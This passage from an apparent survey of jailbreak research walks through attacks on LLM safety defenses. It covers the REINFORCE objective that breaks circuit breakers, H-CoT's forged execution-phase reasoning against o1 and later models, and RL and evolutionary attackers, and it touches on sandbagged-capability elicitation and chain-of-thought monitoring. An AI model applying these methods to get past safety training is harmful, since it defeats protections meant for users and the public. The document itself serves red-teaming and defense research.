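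Automated attackers with greater resources have exceeded the human red teamers' success rate against circuit breakers. FLRT did so with access to the weights, and an attacker trained with reinforcement learning did so in an October 2025 study that also included a competition with more than 500 people. Neither test used the 240 requests that the red teamers worked on, and both tested only circuit breakers, so they provide no evidence about LAT, DeRTa or Cygnet.

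## Gibberish outputs and badly chosen attack objectives (mid-2024 to early 2025)

The red teamers who attacked the circuit-breaker model sometimes got gibberish instead of a refusal or a harmful answer, and automated attacks on rerouted models often end the same way. Gibberish is useless to an attacker, so it is right to count it as a failed attack. But the attack may have failed either because the defense made the harmful answer unreachable or because the attack optimized for the wrong objective.

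In *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) kept GCG's search procedure but replaced its objective. Their attack looks for prompts that make the model's own answers more harmful according to a judge, rather than prompts that make one fixed opening more probable. On Llama-3 defended with circuit breakers, the new objective raised the attack success rate from 2% to 23%, and to about 50% when the attack started from better example answers.

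### Why rerouted models write gibberish

Zou and colleagues expected some nonsense because rerouting does not specify a new direction for harmful internal states. They describe the aim as sending harmful processes to "incoherent or refusal representations". They also found that the vectors representing these states often became much longer after rerouting took effect, although the training did not control their length. The later layers then predict the next token from vectors unlike any they normally receive. Because the model's output is also fed back to it as input, one meaningless phrase probably makes another more likely, which would explain why these answers often repeat a few words endlessly.

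A model under attack can start on harmful content, then switch to meaningless text before it reveals anything dangerous. Zou and colleagues say this is common. They saw it on Mistral-7B when they prefilled a harmful opening and split the name of a drug in it with hyphens.

This kind of defense can provide much of the same measured protection with readable refusals instead of gibberish. Zou and colleagues also trained small classifiers to recognize harmful internal states, stop the answer and show a refusal message. Over five test settings, the better classifier lowered Llama-3's average attack success rate from 32.6% to 6.8%, while rerouting lowered it to 3.1%. On Mistral, the classifier lowered the rate from 80.6% to 14.3%, and rerouting lowered it to 11.2%. The attackers in these tests did not know about the classifier, so the results are little evidence of how it would perform against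 an adaptive attack.

### What gibberish says about robustness

When an attacked model outputs gibberish, the transcript looks the same whether the defense worked or the attack was weak. Telling these apart requires a better attack. The defense has worked if no attack gets past the gibberish, but if a modified attack obtains the harmful content from the same model, the gibberish showed only that the earlier attack was weak.

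For circuit breakers, such evidence appeared within weeks, when Confirm Labs got a harmful answer by changing GCG's target string. In a discussion of *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, the team said it had often seen this with well-defended models. Llama 2 and Phi-3 were the hardest open models it had attacked, but both were easy to defeat with a different target string.

A model can also have a low attack success rate because it writes gibberish in response to everything. *AnchorRep* (2026), which proposes another defense based on internal representations, therefore measures gibberish separately, on 1,320 harmless prompts from OR-Bench. It counts an answer as garbled if a trained classifier flags it with confidence above 0.85 or if it fails one of three simple checks:

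- fewer than 8% of its words are common ones such as "the" and "of";
- a single token makes up more than a quarter of it;
- some string of ten characters occurs at least 15 times.

Versions of the defense that acted on early layers had a 0% attack success rate but produced garbled text, which a check for refusal phrases would have missed. The five final models gave no garbled answers, but some competing defenses got stuck in repetition loops, which the researchers confirmed by reading the flagged answers. An attack success rate near zero therefore means little for a defense that disrupts internal states unless someone also tests whether the model still answers harmless prompts coherently.

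### Consistent and inconsistent objectives

An attack that optimizes for a target string can get a model to produce that string without getting a harmful answer. Geisler and colleagues give an example from Gemma 1.1 7B, a model without circuit breakers. GCG found a suffix that gave the compliant opening a probability of more than 60%, which is close to ideal under GCG's objective, but the model then completed the answer harmlessly. A model with circuit breakers can also produce the opening without a harmful answer, but it writes nonsense afterward.

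The objective is at fault here because a higher score does not have to mean a stronger attack. Let $J(\tilde{x})$ be the score that an attack assigns to a prompt $\tilde{x}$, and $S(\tilde{x})$ the probability that the model gives a harmful answer to it. The objective is consistent if, for any two prompts,

$$J(\tilde{x}_1) > J(\tilde{x}_2) \;\Rightarrow\; S(\tilde{x}_1) > S(\tilde{x}_2).$$

Suppose one prompt produces the target string 60% of the time and a harmful answer 1% of the time, while another produces the target string 5% of the time and a harmful answer 30% of the time. GCG would choose the first prompt. A better optimizer would only find prompts like the first one more reliably. Tramèr and colleagues had already identified inconsistent loss functions in 2020 as a reason tests of image defenses failed.

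A target string covers only the first 20 or so tokens of an answer. An ordinary model that has begun to comply tends to continue, so a high probability for those tokens is often a reasonable proxy for a successful attack. The proxy is less reliable for models with circuit breakers, because rerouting may turn the output into gibberish at any later token.

### How the REINFORCE attack works

Geisler and colleagues optimize the expected harmfulness of the model's answers. If $P(y \mid \tilde{x})$ is the probability that the model responds to the prompt $\tilde{x}$ with the answer $y$, and $r(y)$ is the judge's score for that answer, from 0 for harmless to 1 for harmful, the attacker looks for

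$$\tilde{x}^{*} = \arg\max_{\tilde{x}} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P(\cdot \mid \tilde{x})}\big[r(y)\big].$$

If the judge's scores are accurate probabilities, this expectation is the probability of a harmful answer, so the objective is consistent by construction. It also adapts to the model, since any harmful answer counts, whatever its wording. In some successful attacks on models without circuit breakers, the model refused in its first sentences and then gave the harmful answer, a pattern that a target-string objective does not reward.

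The difficulty is that an attacker can't compute the expectation directly, because there are far too many possible answers. REINFORCE, a standard method from reinforcement learning published in 1992, estimates its gradient from a few samples. The score $r(y)$ does not depend on the attacker's changes to the prompt, because the judge sees only the original request and the answer. The gradient is therefore

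$$\nabla \sum_{y} P(y \mid \tilde{x})\, r(y) = \sum_{y} P(y \mid \tilde{x})\, r(y)\, \nabla \log P(y \mid \tilde{x}) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(y)\, \nabla \log P(y \mid \tilde{x})\big].$$

In practice, the attacker samples some answers, scores them, and changes the prompt to make the high-scoring ones more probable. With only a few samples, this estimate is noisy. The leave-one-out baseline reduces the noise by comparing each answer's score with the average score of the others. For $K$ answers $y_1, \dots, y_K$ with scores $r_1, \dots, r_K$, the estimate is proportional to

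$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} \Big[r_i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j\Big]\, \nabla \log P(y_i \mid \tilde{x}).$$

Suppose the judge scores three answers 1, 0 and 0, where 1 means harmful and 0 means harmless. For the harmful answer, the other two scores average 0. For each harmless answer, they average $(1+0)/2 = 0.5$. Subtracting these averages from the answers' own scores gives the weights in brackets, which are $+1$, $-0.5$ and $-0.5$. The next change to the prompt should make the harmful answer more probable and the harmless ones less probable.

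If all the answers have the same score, every weight is zero and the attack gets no guidance. This would happen often against a well-defended model, so Geisler and colleagues include one extra, imaginary answer with a score of 0.1 in the average. The weights for three answers then change as follows:

| Scores | Weights with the plain baseline | Weights with the extra answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | +1, −0.5, −0.5 | +0.97, −0.37, −0.37 |
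| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | −0.03, −0.03, −0.03 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | +0.30, +0.30, +0.30 |

The search now moves away from the answers when all of them are harmless and makes them more probable when all of them are harmful.

Random samples would rarely be harmful at the start of an attack, so the method uses up to four chosen answers at each step:

- a seed answer, usually GCG's target string, which the model continues up to 128 tokens;
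- the answer the model gives when it always picks the most probable token;
- one random answer;
- the best harmful answer that the attack has found so far, if there is one.

The seed's opening always gets a score of at least 0.5. Early on, when the model still refuses, the attack therefore works much like ordinary GCG but also optimizes against the refusals. Once the model produces a harmful answer of its own, the attack can optimize for that answer instead.

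The rest of the search follows GCG, but with the new loss. In an example on the original Llama-3, a random answer was harmful at step 7 and the most probable answer at step 17. After that, the seed answer became less probable again although the attack was working, so the attack would have scored worse if the objective had been to produce a target string.

Geisler and colleagues acknowledge that the new loss is not strictly consistent either. The four answers are not a fair sample of what the model would write, and their weights change from step to step, so a lower loss at a later step does not always mean a better attack. Within one step, the attack compares all candidate suffixes on the same answers with the same weights, so the changing weights do not affect that comparison.

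Each step of the method also takes longer. On Llama-3, a step took 2.6 to 13.2 seconds, depending on how long and how harmful the answers were, compared with 1.3 seconds for standard GCG. On the original Llama-3, the method still outperformed standard GCG over most running times, even when GCG could take 5,000 steps. The team did not publish that comparison for circuit breakers.

### Results on circuit breakers

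Geisler and colleagues ran their attack once on each of HarmBench's 200 standard requests and used HarmBench's judge to score answers of up to 512 tokens. They also tried openings from AdvPrefix, which looks for openings that the model is already fairly likely to write and that lead to harmful answers when prefilled. They chose these openings for the original Llama-3, not for the rerouted model.

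| Objective | Target or seed answer | Llama-3-8B | Rerouted Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target string | HarmBench's standard opening | 35% | 2% |
| Target string | AdvPrefix opening | 70% | 14% |
| REINFORCE | HarmBench's standard opening | 73% | 23% |
| REINFORCE | AdvPrefix opening | 81% | 48% |
| REINFORCE | Harmful answer from the original Llama-3 | – | 50%, on a subset of requests |

The 23% and 50% results come from the same attack on the same model, but with different seeds and test requests. The 23% result used HarmBench's standard opening as the seed and covered all 200 requests. The 50% result used the most harmful answer that an earlier attack had obtained from the original Llama-3, and covered only requests on which that earlier attack had succeeded, which are probably easier. If those requests are the 73% in the table and the attack would have failed on all the others, its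 success rate over all 200 would be about 37%.

The AdvPrefix result has no such restriction and is almost as high, at 48%, so most of the increase from 23% seems to come from the better seed. The AdvPrefix result is also more relevant to security, because an attacker who uses a harmful answer from the original model as the seed already has a harmful answer to that request and gains little from a second one. The 50% is still evidence that the rerouted model can produce such content.

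On the original Llama-3, replacing the standard opening with a better one raised the success rate from 35% to 70%, nearly as much as REINFORCE did. On the rerouted model, a better opening alone raised it only to 14%. One would expect this if the original model usually continues after a well-chosen opening, while the rerouted model often breaks down later in its response, where only the new objective can detect the failure.

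### Harmful answers that fall apart

Even when the REINFORCE attack succeeds, a rerouted model may give only part of a harmful answer. Geisler and colleagues note that it often begins to stutter late in its response. They published a random sample of the successful attacks on this model, and in at least four of them the text turns into repeated words or fragments within the first few lines. The judge still counted these as harmful because HarmBench's criteria require a clear attempt, not a correct or complete answer.

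The attack's design may contribute to this. It considers only the first 128 tokens of each answer and gives the first token five times as much weight as the last, so it does nothing to keep the later text coherent. A longer window might work better but would take more computation. A reader of *Breaking Circuit Breakers* warned in 2024 that some apparent jailbreaks fail as soon as a request needs detailed knowledge. An answer that breaks down after a few lines would be most damaging for such requests.

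*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) measures a similar effect in models that hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. Its method tries to restore the ability without the password by changing the model's internal activations. On a rerouted model, this seemed to recover 89% of the hidden ability, judging by the probability of the correct answer token. But when the model wrote freely, its coherence was only 0.45, compared with about 1.0 when it had the password, and coherent recovery was 35%. Models without rerouting showed no such gap. The experiment used only three training runs and did not involve harmful requests, but it shows that a one-token measurement can miss the damage rerouting does to the rest of the text.

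Using a judge inside the attack could inflate the success rate further. The REINFORCE version of GCG used the HarmBench judge both as its reward and for the final evaluation, so it may have found harmless answers that this judge labels harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of such judges, lists the attack among those at risk of this.

Geisler and colleagues also tested a version of projected gradient descent adapted to text, using a smaller judge as the reward. On Gemma 1.1 2B, the success rate at 128 tokens was 96% according to that judge, but 70% according to the judge used for the final evaluation. With a target string, which involves no judge during the search, the two rates were 66% and 58%. The attack had apparently learned some of the smaller judge's mistakes.

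For these reasons, 48% probably overestimates how often the attack gets a usable harmful answer from the rerouted model. But the 2% for standard GCG comes from the same judge, so the increase is hard to explain by general leniency alone. The evidence suggests that GCG's objective has a large weakness, but it doesn't give a reliable figure for how much useful harmful content an attacker would get.

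### How far the comparison with gradient masking holds

The case resembles gradient masking in image classifiers, where standard attacks also failed although successful inputs existed. A poor attack objective can also cause this kind of failure. Rerouting adds none of the random or non-differentiable steps that Athalye and colleagues found in image defenses, so the model would have had to learn any masking during training.

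The embedding attack provides some evidence of gradient masking. It was sensitive to the learning rate and improved after Schwinn and Geisler switched to signed steps and a better starting point, which suggests that the sizes of the gradients were a poor guide. But the signs of the gradients came from the same rerouted model and still led the search to harmful answers, so the problem seems to be more the gradients' scale than a complete loss of useful information.

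Attacks that don't use gradients have also done much better than GCG. The multi-turn attack Crescendo did so in the test by Bullwinkel and colleagues. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) describes an even simpler attack, which sends a request up to 10,000 times with random changes to its spelling and capitalization. The attack succeeded on more than half of the requests for each of eight models, and the paper reports that it also broke rerouted Llama-3.

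When gradient-free attacks succeed more often than a gradient-based one, this is a warning sign of gradient masking, but only if both search the same kind of input for the same goal. Crescendo uses whole conversations. Best-of-N changes the request itself and gets thousands of chances to be judged successful, and many of its recorded successes may be false positives. GCG adds one short suffix to an unchanged request and aims for a fixed opening in the model's response. Any of these differences could explain the gap in success rates, even if the gradients are good.

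A fairer comparison would remove the gradients but keep the type of prompt. *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024) comes close. It uses a language model to write large numbers of GCG-like suffixes, without computing gradients on the target. The attack succeeded on only 10 of 520 AdvBench requests (1.9%) against a version of Llama-2-7B-Chat that its developers had rerouted themselves with the published code. If bad gradients had been the main obstacle for GCG, this attack should have done much better. *AmpleGCG-Plus* suggests that the few successes may have occurred because unusual suffixes led to internal states that the circuit-breaker training did not cover. Of the 65 suffixes that worked, 43 were not in the attack model's training data.

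REINFORCE seems to provide the strongest evidence against gradient masking. It computes gradients through the same rerouted model as GCG and uses the same kind of suffix and number of search steps, but succeeds far more often. However, it also runs the model on 512 candidates at each step and picks the best by exact loss, so it might succeed even with poor gradients.

Geisler and colleagues tested this possibility on the original Llama-3. When they chose token swaps at random and used the REINFORCE loss only to select the best candidate, the attack still outperformed standard GCG by a large margin. GCG's ordinary gradient also worked well with the new selection rule. Random swaps did worse than swaps guided by either gradient, so the gradients helped somewhat, but much of the improvement came from selecting candidates by a better objective. The published comparison covers only the original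 model, so it does not directly show how useful the rerouted model's gradients are.

As with gradient masking, a failed attack made the model look robust, but the cause was only partly the same. Gradient sizes probably contributed to the failure of the original embedding attack. For attacks that use real text, the evidence points mainly to the objective. Even with perfect gradients, GCG could have optimized for an opening that the model would not follow with a harmful answer. A developer who checked for masking in the usual way, by trying similar suffixes without gradients, would probably have found another success rate near zero and taken it as confirmation that the model was robust.

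## Forged reasoning against models trained to reason about safety (December 2024 to early 2025)

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before answering, unlike the models that circuit breakers, LAT and DeRTa protect, which start answering immediately. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (December 2024) describes a method for teaching a model the company's written safety rules and training it to reason about them in its chain of thought. OpenAI used the method on o1 and its other o-series models, and reported that o1 resisted known jailbreaks much better than GPT-4o.

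Two months later, Kuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *H-CoT*, got harmful answers from o1 in 94.6% of attempts using only chat access. Their "hijacking chain-of-thought" attack adds text to the request that imitates the reasoning of a model already working on the task.

### How deliberative alignment works

OpenAI gives two reasons why ordinary refusal training fails. The model has to respond at once, even to a difficult borderline request, and it has to work out the rules from large numbers of labeled examples. Some earlier methods also start from written rules, but they use the rules only to label the examples, so the model never sees them. Deliberative alignment puts the content of the rules into the training text:

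1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Give it safety-related requests, with the rules for that kind of request in the system prompt, and let it write a chain of thought and an answer.
3. Score the results with a reward model that can also see the rules, and discard the poor ones.
4. Delete the rules from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the remaining requests, chains of thought and answers.
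5. Continue with reinforcement learning, using the same reward model to score new answers.

Because of the deletion in step 4, the model has to learn to recall the relevant rules by itself. Nobody has to write or label answers by hand, so the data is cheap to produce, but AI models judge most of it. In *On Deliberative Alignment*, the blogger thezvi worried that such a loop could reinforce initial mistakes, although OpenAI does check the finished model against human judgments.

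OpenAI illustrates the result with a request that a user encoded in a simple letter-substitution cipher. In its chain of thought, o1 decoded the message, recognized it as a request for help evading the police, recalled the policy on illegal behavior and refused. A model that had learned only to refuse requests that look harmful might have missed this one.

### What o1 was tested on

The o1 system card, OpenAI's (2024) report on the model's safety tests, compares o1 with GPT-4o on four sets of known jailbreaks, drawn from ChatGPT users, public sources, human red teamers and the StrongREJECT benchmark. For StrongREJECT, OpenAI combined each harmful request with many jailbreak techniques and averaged the safety scores of the worst 10% of answers. This is stricter than averaging over all techniques because it approximates an attacker who knows which techniques work best on each request. OpenAI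 reports large improvements over GPT-4o, especially on StrongREJECT.

On a difficult set of harmful requests, 92% of o1's answers contained no unsafe content, compared with 71.3% of GPT-4o's. o1 also answered slightly more of XSTest's harmless prompts (94%, compared with 92.4%), so the improvement didn't come from refusing more requests in general. Rerouting, by contrast, had made Llama-3 refuse more harmless requests.

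The results were less clear when people attacked o1 directly. In a public competition run by Gray Swan, 6% of attempts to get harmful text from o1 succeeded, compared with about 3.5% for GPT-4o. OpenAI attributes this to o1's longer, more detailed answers, which were more likely to cross the classifier's threshold for a violation once someone had got past the refusal. In a separate test, red teamers who talked to both models without knowing which was which rated o1 as safer in 60% of the conversations that produced something unsafe, and GPT-4o as safer in 28%.

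As thezvi pointed out, the jailbreaks in OpenAI's benchmarks were designed for models without deliberative alignment. The attacks were static, and none targeted o1's reasoning.

### Does more reasoning make a model more robust?

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested whether more reasoning makes o1-preview and o1-mini more resistant to attack. They changed only how much computation the models spent on reasoning and did no adversarial training.

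The clearest results come from arithmetic problems. The model had to solve a problem and ignore a marked passage, in which the attacker tried to make it answer 42 or add one to the correct result. Longer attacks worked better, but for an attack of any given length, the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned more. The same happened when the attacker hid instructions in a web page that the model was reading. Even embedding attacks usually became less effective with more reasoning, though enough unrestricted vectors still brought the success rate close to 100%.

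To test harmful requests, Zaremba and colleagues let a language model rewrite each request up to 25 times, learning from its failures. The attacker succeeded within a few attempts however long the target reasoned. The researchers attribute this to the scoring, because the attacker often removed the harmful intent and the target then gave general information that broke none of OpenAI's rules. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment still provides no evidence that extra reasoning stops an adaptive attacker from getting answers to harmful requests.

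In one test, 40 human red teamers attacked o1-preview at five reasoning levels, without knowing which level they faced, until they had 20 successful prompts for each. The team then tested each level with the 80 prompts that had succeeded against the other four.

| Reasoning level | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
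| Success of prompts from other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

With only 20 successes per level, chance could easily shift the average by two attempts at the lowest level and five at the highest. The difference between those two levels is probably real, but the differences among the middle three could easily be due to chance. Extra reasoning roughly doubled the average number of attempts needed to find a jailbreak, but a person willing to try a few dozen times would still usually succeed.

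Attackers can also interfere with the reasoning itself. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini reason less, which made it easier to attack, although the prompt worked less well on o1-preview. A developer could detect this by watching for unusually short reasoning. At every reasoning level except the lowest, attacks also succeeded more often on the 5% of answers with the most reasoning than on answers with a typical amount. The researchers think the model sometimes gets stuck in unproductive loops.

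More reasoning also can't easily repair an error made before the reasoning starts. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), a study of attacks on images, tested Claude on descriptions of altered pictures. When a vision model without robustness training had written the descriptions, extra reasoning did not make Claude's classifications more robust.

### How H-CoT works

Kuo and colleagues divide the reasoning of a model like o1 into two phases. In the justification phase, $T_J$, the model considers whether its rules allow it to answer. In the execution phase, $T_E$, it works out the answer. For a request $x$ that the model accepts, the process leading to the output $O(x)$ is

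$$x \rightarrow T_J \rightarrow T_E \rightarrow O(x).$$

The phases can alternate, and if the model decides to refuse in the first, it normally never reaches the second.

The obvious attack is to forge the justification. The researchers tried adding a statement that the request complied with the rules, but o1 still recognized the request as harmful and refused. They then forged only execution-phase text, $\tilde{T}_E$, modeled on what o1 displayed while answering milder questions. This produced the shorter path

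$$[x, \tilde{T}_E] \rightarrow T_E \rightarrow O(x).$$

The model behaved as if it had already decided to answer. Unlike prefilling, H-CoT puts the forged text in the user's message, and the model still writes its own chain of thought afterwards.

Kuo and colleagues suggest that a forged justification fails because it gives the model a specific claim to compare with its rules, while forged execution text contains no such claim and leads the model into solving the task. They describe this idea using information theory but call it an analogy, not a proof.

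Some of the researchers' observations on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking support the idea that models imitate the supplied reasoning. When they reused reasoning from an answer that had listed four criminal strategies, the new answers consistently listed at least four. Reasoning from an answer that began with "certainly" led to five more answers that began the same way.

For o1, the mechanism is less certain. ChatGPT showed users summaries of o1's reasoning, written by a separate model, so the forged text imitated those summaries and not the words o1 produces when it reasons. The forged text may have worked because o1 treated it as its own reasoning, or just because it made the task look already under way. A useful control would present the same content as ordinary prose. The two older attacks in the comparison don't do this, since one hides the request in fiction and the other disguises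 it as a cipher.

### The experiment and its results

Kuo and colleagues wrote 50 requests in ten categories, including terrorism, cybercrime, drugs and self-harm. In each request, the user claims to be preparing teaching material for an audience such as police officers or criminology students, but asks how to commit the crime rather than prevent it. The team made ten attempts per request on o1 and o3-mini and five on the other models. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

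| Model | Request alone | DeepInception (fiction) | SelfCipher (cipher) | H-CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 32.0 | 94.6 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | 5.0 | 34.0 | 97.6 |
| o3-mini | 8.4 | 28.6 | 75.4 | 98.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.2 | – | – | 96.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 91.6 | – | – | 100.0 |

The paper also reports that o1's refusal rate fell from about 98% to below 2% in some settings. In the table, however, an average of 5.4% of H-CoT attempts on o1 failed, and some of those failures may have been harmless answers, such as advice on crime prevention, rather than refusals. DeepSeek-R1's refusal rate fell from about 20% to 4%. Gemini refused less than 10% of the time even before the attack.

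H-CoT's answers were also more harmful than those from the other attacks. A language model rated every answer from 0 to 5, with failures counted as 0. On o1, SelfCipher averaged 0.50 over all attempts, or about 1.6 per success, compared with about 4.5 per success for H-CoT. Many of SelfCipher's successes were therefore nearly useless to an attacker, while H-CoT's apparently contained the detailed instructions that o1 had refused to give.

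### What the comparison between models leaves open

The researchers selected requests that o1 would refuse. This partly explains its refusal rate of 98% or 99% before the attack, and it biases the comparison with DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini in o1's favor. The rise from 0.8% to 94.6% doesn't have this problem, because both figures are for o1 on the same requests.

Against DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini, the attack usually reused reasoning from an earlier attempt that had already produced a harmful answer, so a second success gave an attacker little. These results also are not evidence about deliberative alignment, because only OpenAI's models are documented to have had that training.

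OpenAI changed o1 during the study. Kuo and colleagues ran their main tests through the ChatGPT website in January 2025, then repeated some in February and found o1 noticeably less safe in several categories. Connecting through proxy servers in other locations also changed the results. The researchers suspect that competition from DeepSeek-R1 led OpenAI to trade safety for performance, but their only evidence is that the two events coincided. H-CoT's success rate stayed high in all these conditions, so the changes make o1's original refusal rate less certain but cast little doubt on the attack's effectiveness.

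The test set is also small. The percentages imply that the sexual crime category contained only two requests, too few to support a separate conclusion. Repeating each request ten times measures how consistently the model responds to it, but not how well the attack would work on other requests. But a small sample can't explain a difference of more than 90 percentage points on o1.

### H-CoT on later models

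In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) ran H-CoT on newer models with 100 HarmBench requests, using their own implementation, which followed the original settings.

| Model | ASR of H-CoT |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% |
| o4-mini | 65% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 66% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 11% |

The o4-mini result matters most for deliberative alignment, because OpenAI's *o3 o4 mini system card* says that this model reasons about safety policies in the same way. OpenAI reported that, on known jailbreaks, 96% of o4-mini's answers on StrongREJECT and 99% of its answers to prompts from human red teamers were not unsafe. But an attack designed for reasoning models still succeeded on about two thirds of requests, months after the attack was published.

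The lower rates don't show how much the newer models had improved, since the requests, judge and implementation had all changed. Zhao and colleagues were also presenting a competing attack, so they had less reason to tune H-CoT. Claude 4 Sonnet's 11% is particularly weak evidence of general robustness, because Zhao and colleagues' attack, which first makes the model work through a long harmless puzzle, succeeded on 94% of the same requests.

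### Should users see the reasoning?

Kuo and colleagues recommend hiding any reasoning that concerns safety, because it shows attackers how the model interprets its rules and gives them examples to imitate. Wu and Xiang (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, give another reason to hide it. They confirmed that smaller open models also become more robust when they reason longer if the attacker can't see the reasoning, but found that the models consistently become less robust if the attacker can. A longer chain of thought presumably has more places where harmful content can appear, even if the final answer is a refusal.

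The main safety argument for readable reasoning is that it lets people monitor the model. OpenAI tested this by having GPT-4o search o1-preview's chains of thought for signs of deception, and GPT-4o flagged 0.17% of about 100,000 responses. Only the developer needs to see the reasoning for this kind of monitoring, but hiding it from everyone else makes outside scrutiny harder. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, could not see o1's chain of thought and had to ask the model for short summaries of it.

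OpenAI's summaries give users some idea of how the model reached its answer, and OpenAI trained the summarizer to leave out disallowed content. In a test on harmful requests, only 0.06% of cases had disallowed content in the summary but not in the answer. But H-CoT succeeded with text modeled on these summaries, so removing harmful details is not enough to stop attackers from imitating them.

Hiding the reasoning would not have stopped the attack either. The version of o3-mini in the study displayed no reasoning, yet text imitating o1's style succeeded against it 98% of the time. Text from o1 also worked on the few requests that DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini had refused in every attempt. Hiding a model's reasoning makes it harder to tailor an attack to that model, but attackers can still copy reasoning that other models have displayed. Wu and Xiang also warn that attackers may extract hidden reasoning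 or exploit models that use tools while they reason.

Kuo and colleagues therefore also propose separating anything that looks like reasoning from the user's request. The system would judge the request alone and discard the added text if the request was harmful. This targets the weakness directly, but they did not test it. An attacker who knew about this defense could try to disguise the forged reasoning as ordinary background information.

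OpenAI had started to hide more of its models' reasoning by February 2025, when the web version of o3-mini displayed "None" in place of its reasoning on some dangerous requests. The company continued to use deliberative alignment for o3 and o4-mini. Other researchers have tried to train models to recover after their reasoning goes wrong. *Self-ReSET* (2026) describes one such method, RECAP, which starts the model's chain of thought with flawed reasoning and uses reinforcement learning to reward it for returning to a safe course. *Self-ReSET* has a similar aim, and its evaluation includes H-CoT prompts that Kuo and colleagues published for DeepSeek-R1. Those prompts are now a static attack, so they don't test resistance to newly forged reasoning.

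## Trained attackers and a red-teaming competition against twelve defenses (October 2025)

H-CoT worked because its developers studied how one company's models display their reasoning and tailored the attack to it. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, automated much of this adaptation. They had language models attack twelve published defenses and learn from failed attempts, and they also ran a competition for human attackers. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero.

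Three of the twelve defenses retrain the model. Circuit breakers protect against jailbreaks, while StruQ and Meta-SecAlign protect against instructions hidden in text that a model reads on a user's behalf. The trained attacker succeeded against circuit breakers on 100% of HarmBench requests and against StruQ in every case tested. An evolutionary search succeeded 96% of the time against Meta-SecAlign, compared with about 2% for the fixed attacks its developers used.

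### One loop and four kinds of attacker

Most adaptive attacks on language models follow the same loop:

1. Propose one or more candidate inputs.
2. Score each candidate by running it on the defended system.
3. Select the most promising candidates.
4. Update the method that produces candidates, and repeat.

GCG and the random search from 2024 both fit this description. Nasr and colleagues argue that existing ideas are enough if the attacker adapts them to the defense and uses enough computation. They don't present their own attacks as new ideas.

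They used four versions of the loop. The first was GCG, which they tried on only one defense because they consider gradient attacks on text unreliable. The second uses reinforcement learning to change the weights of a language model that writes the attacks. The third is an evolutionary search that keeps the attacking model's weights fixed but includes earlier attempts and their scores in its prompt. In the fourth, people propose the attacks and learn from the results. For each defense, the team picked the version it expected to work best.

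### How reinforcement learning trains an attacker

The attacker is a language model without safety training, and its prompt includes the methods section of the paper that introduced the defense. It writes an attack, receives the defended model's response and a score, and tries to write a better one. Each session consists of five attempts, and its result is the best score. The team ran 32 sessions for each case.

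They then updated the attacker with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares attempts at the same task with one another. In its standard form, if $G$ sessions on one case have scores $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of session $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)},$$

where std is the standard deviation. Leaving out some terms that keep each update small, the attacker's parameters $\phi$ move in the direction

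$$\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \, \nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(s_i),$$

where $\pi_\phi(s_i)$ is the probability that the attacker writes the text $s_i$ of session $i$. Suppose four sessions score 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8. Their mean is 0.3, and their advantages are about −0.7, −0.7, −0.3 and +1.7. The update makes the attacker more likely to write text like that of the fourth session and less likely to write text like the others.

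The REINFORCE attack on circuit breakers also compared each score with the average of the others, but it used the result to change a single prompt. GRPO changes the attacker's weights, so a trick that works in one session can improve later ones.

As with REINFORCE, the attacker learns nothing when all its attempts get the same score, which would often happen early in training if scores recorded only success or failure. Nasr and colleagues therefore used graded scores, such as the probability the defended model assigns to a target string, which requires access to token probabilities. Against one defense, the attacker's scores stayed low for some time, then rose quickly once a few attempts had partly worked.

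*A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs* (Mohammedalamen, Roice and colleagues, 2026) compared graded and all-or-nothing scores on four small open models. Its attacker learned to choose among five ways of rewriting a prompt and was trained with algorithms older than GRPO. The graded score measured how closely an answer resembled a reference answer, while the all-or-nothing score recorded only whether the resemblance passed a threshold. When safety filters protected the target, graded scores worked better in every combination tested. Without filters, they worked slightly better on two Llama models but worse on the other two. On Qwen3-4B, for example, the success rate was 46.4% with graded scores and 63.1% with all-or-nothing scores. Graded scores therefore seem most useful when successes are rare. The study measured success by resemblance and the absence of refusal words, so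 its success rates are a poor measure of how harmful the answers were.

### How the evolutionary search works

The evolutionary search needs only the defended system's output. Nasr and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro, with its maximum reasoning budget, to write new attacks:

1. Draw some earlier attacks from a database, including both strong and random ones.
2. Show them to Gemini with their scores and the target's responses, and ask for eight new versions.
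3. Run each new version on the target. A second language model reads the result and rates the attack's progress from 1 to 10.
4. Store the new attacks in the database and repeat, up to 800 queries in all.

The database is divided into cells by properties such as an attack's length, and each cell keeps only its best attack. This stops the database from filling up with near-copies of one early success. The team also tried a simpler database, which did slightly worse in a few settings, but they doubt the choice matters much. Most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries.

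### Circuit breakers against the trained attacker

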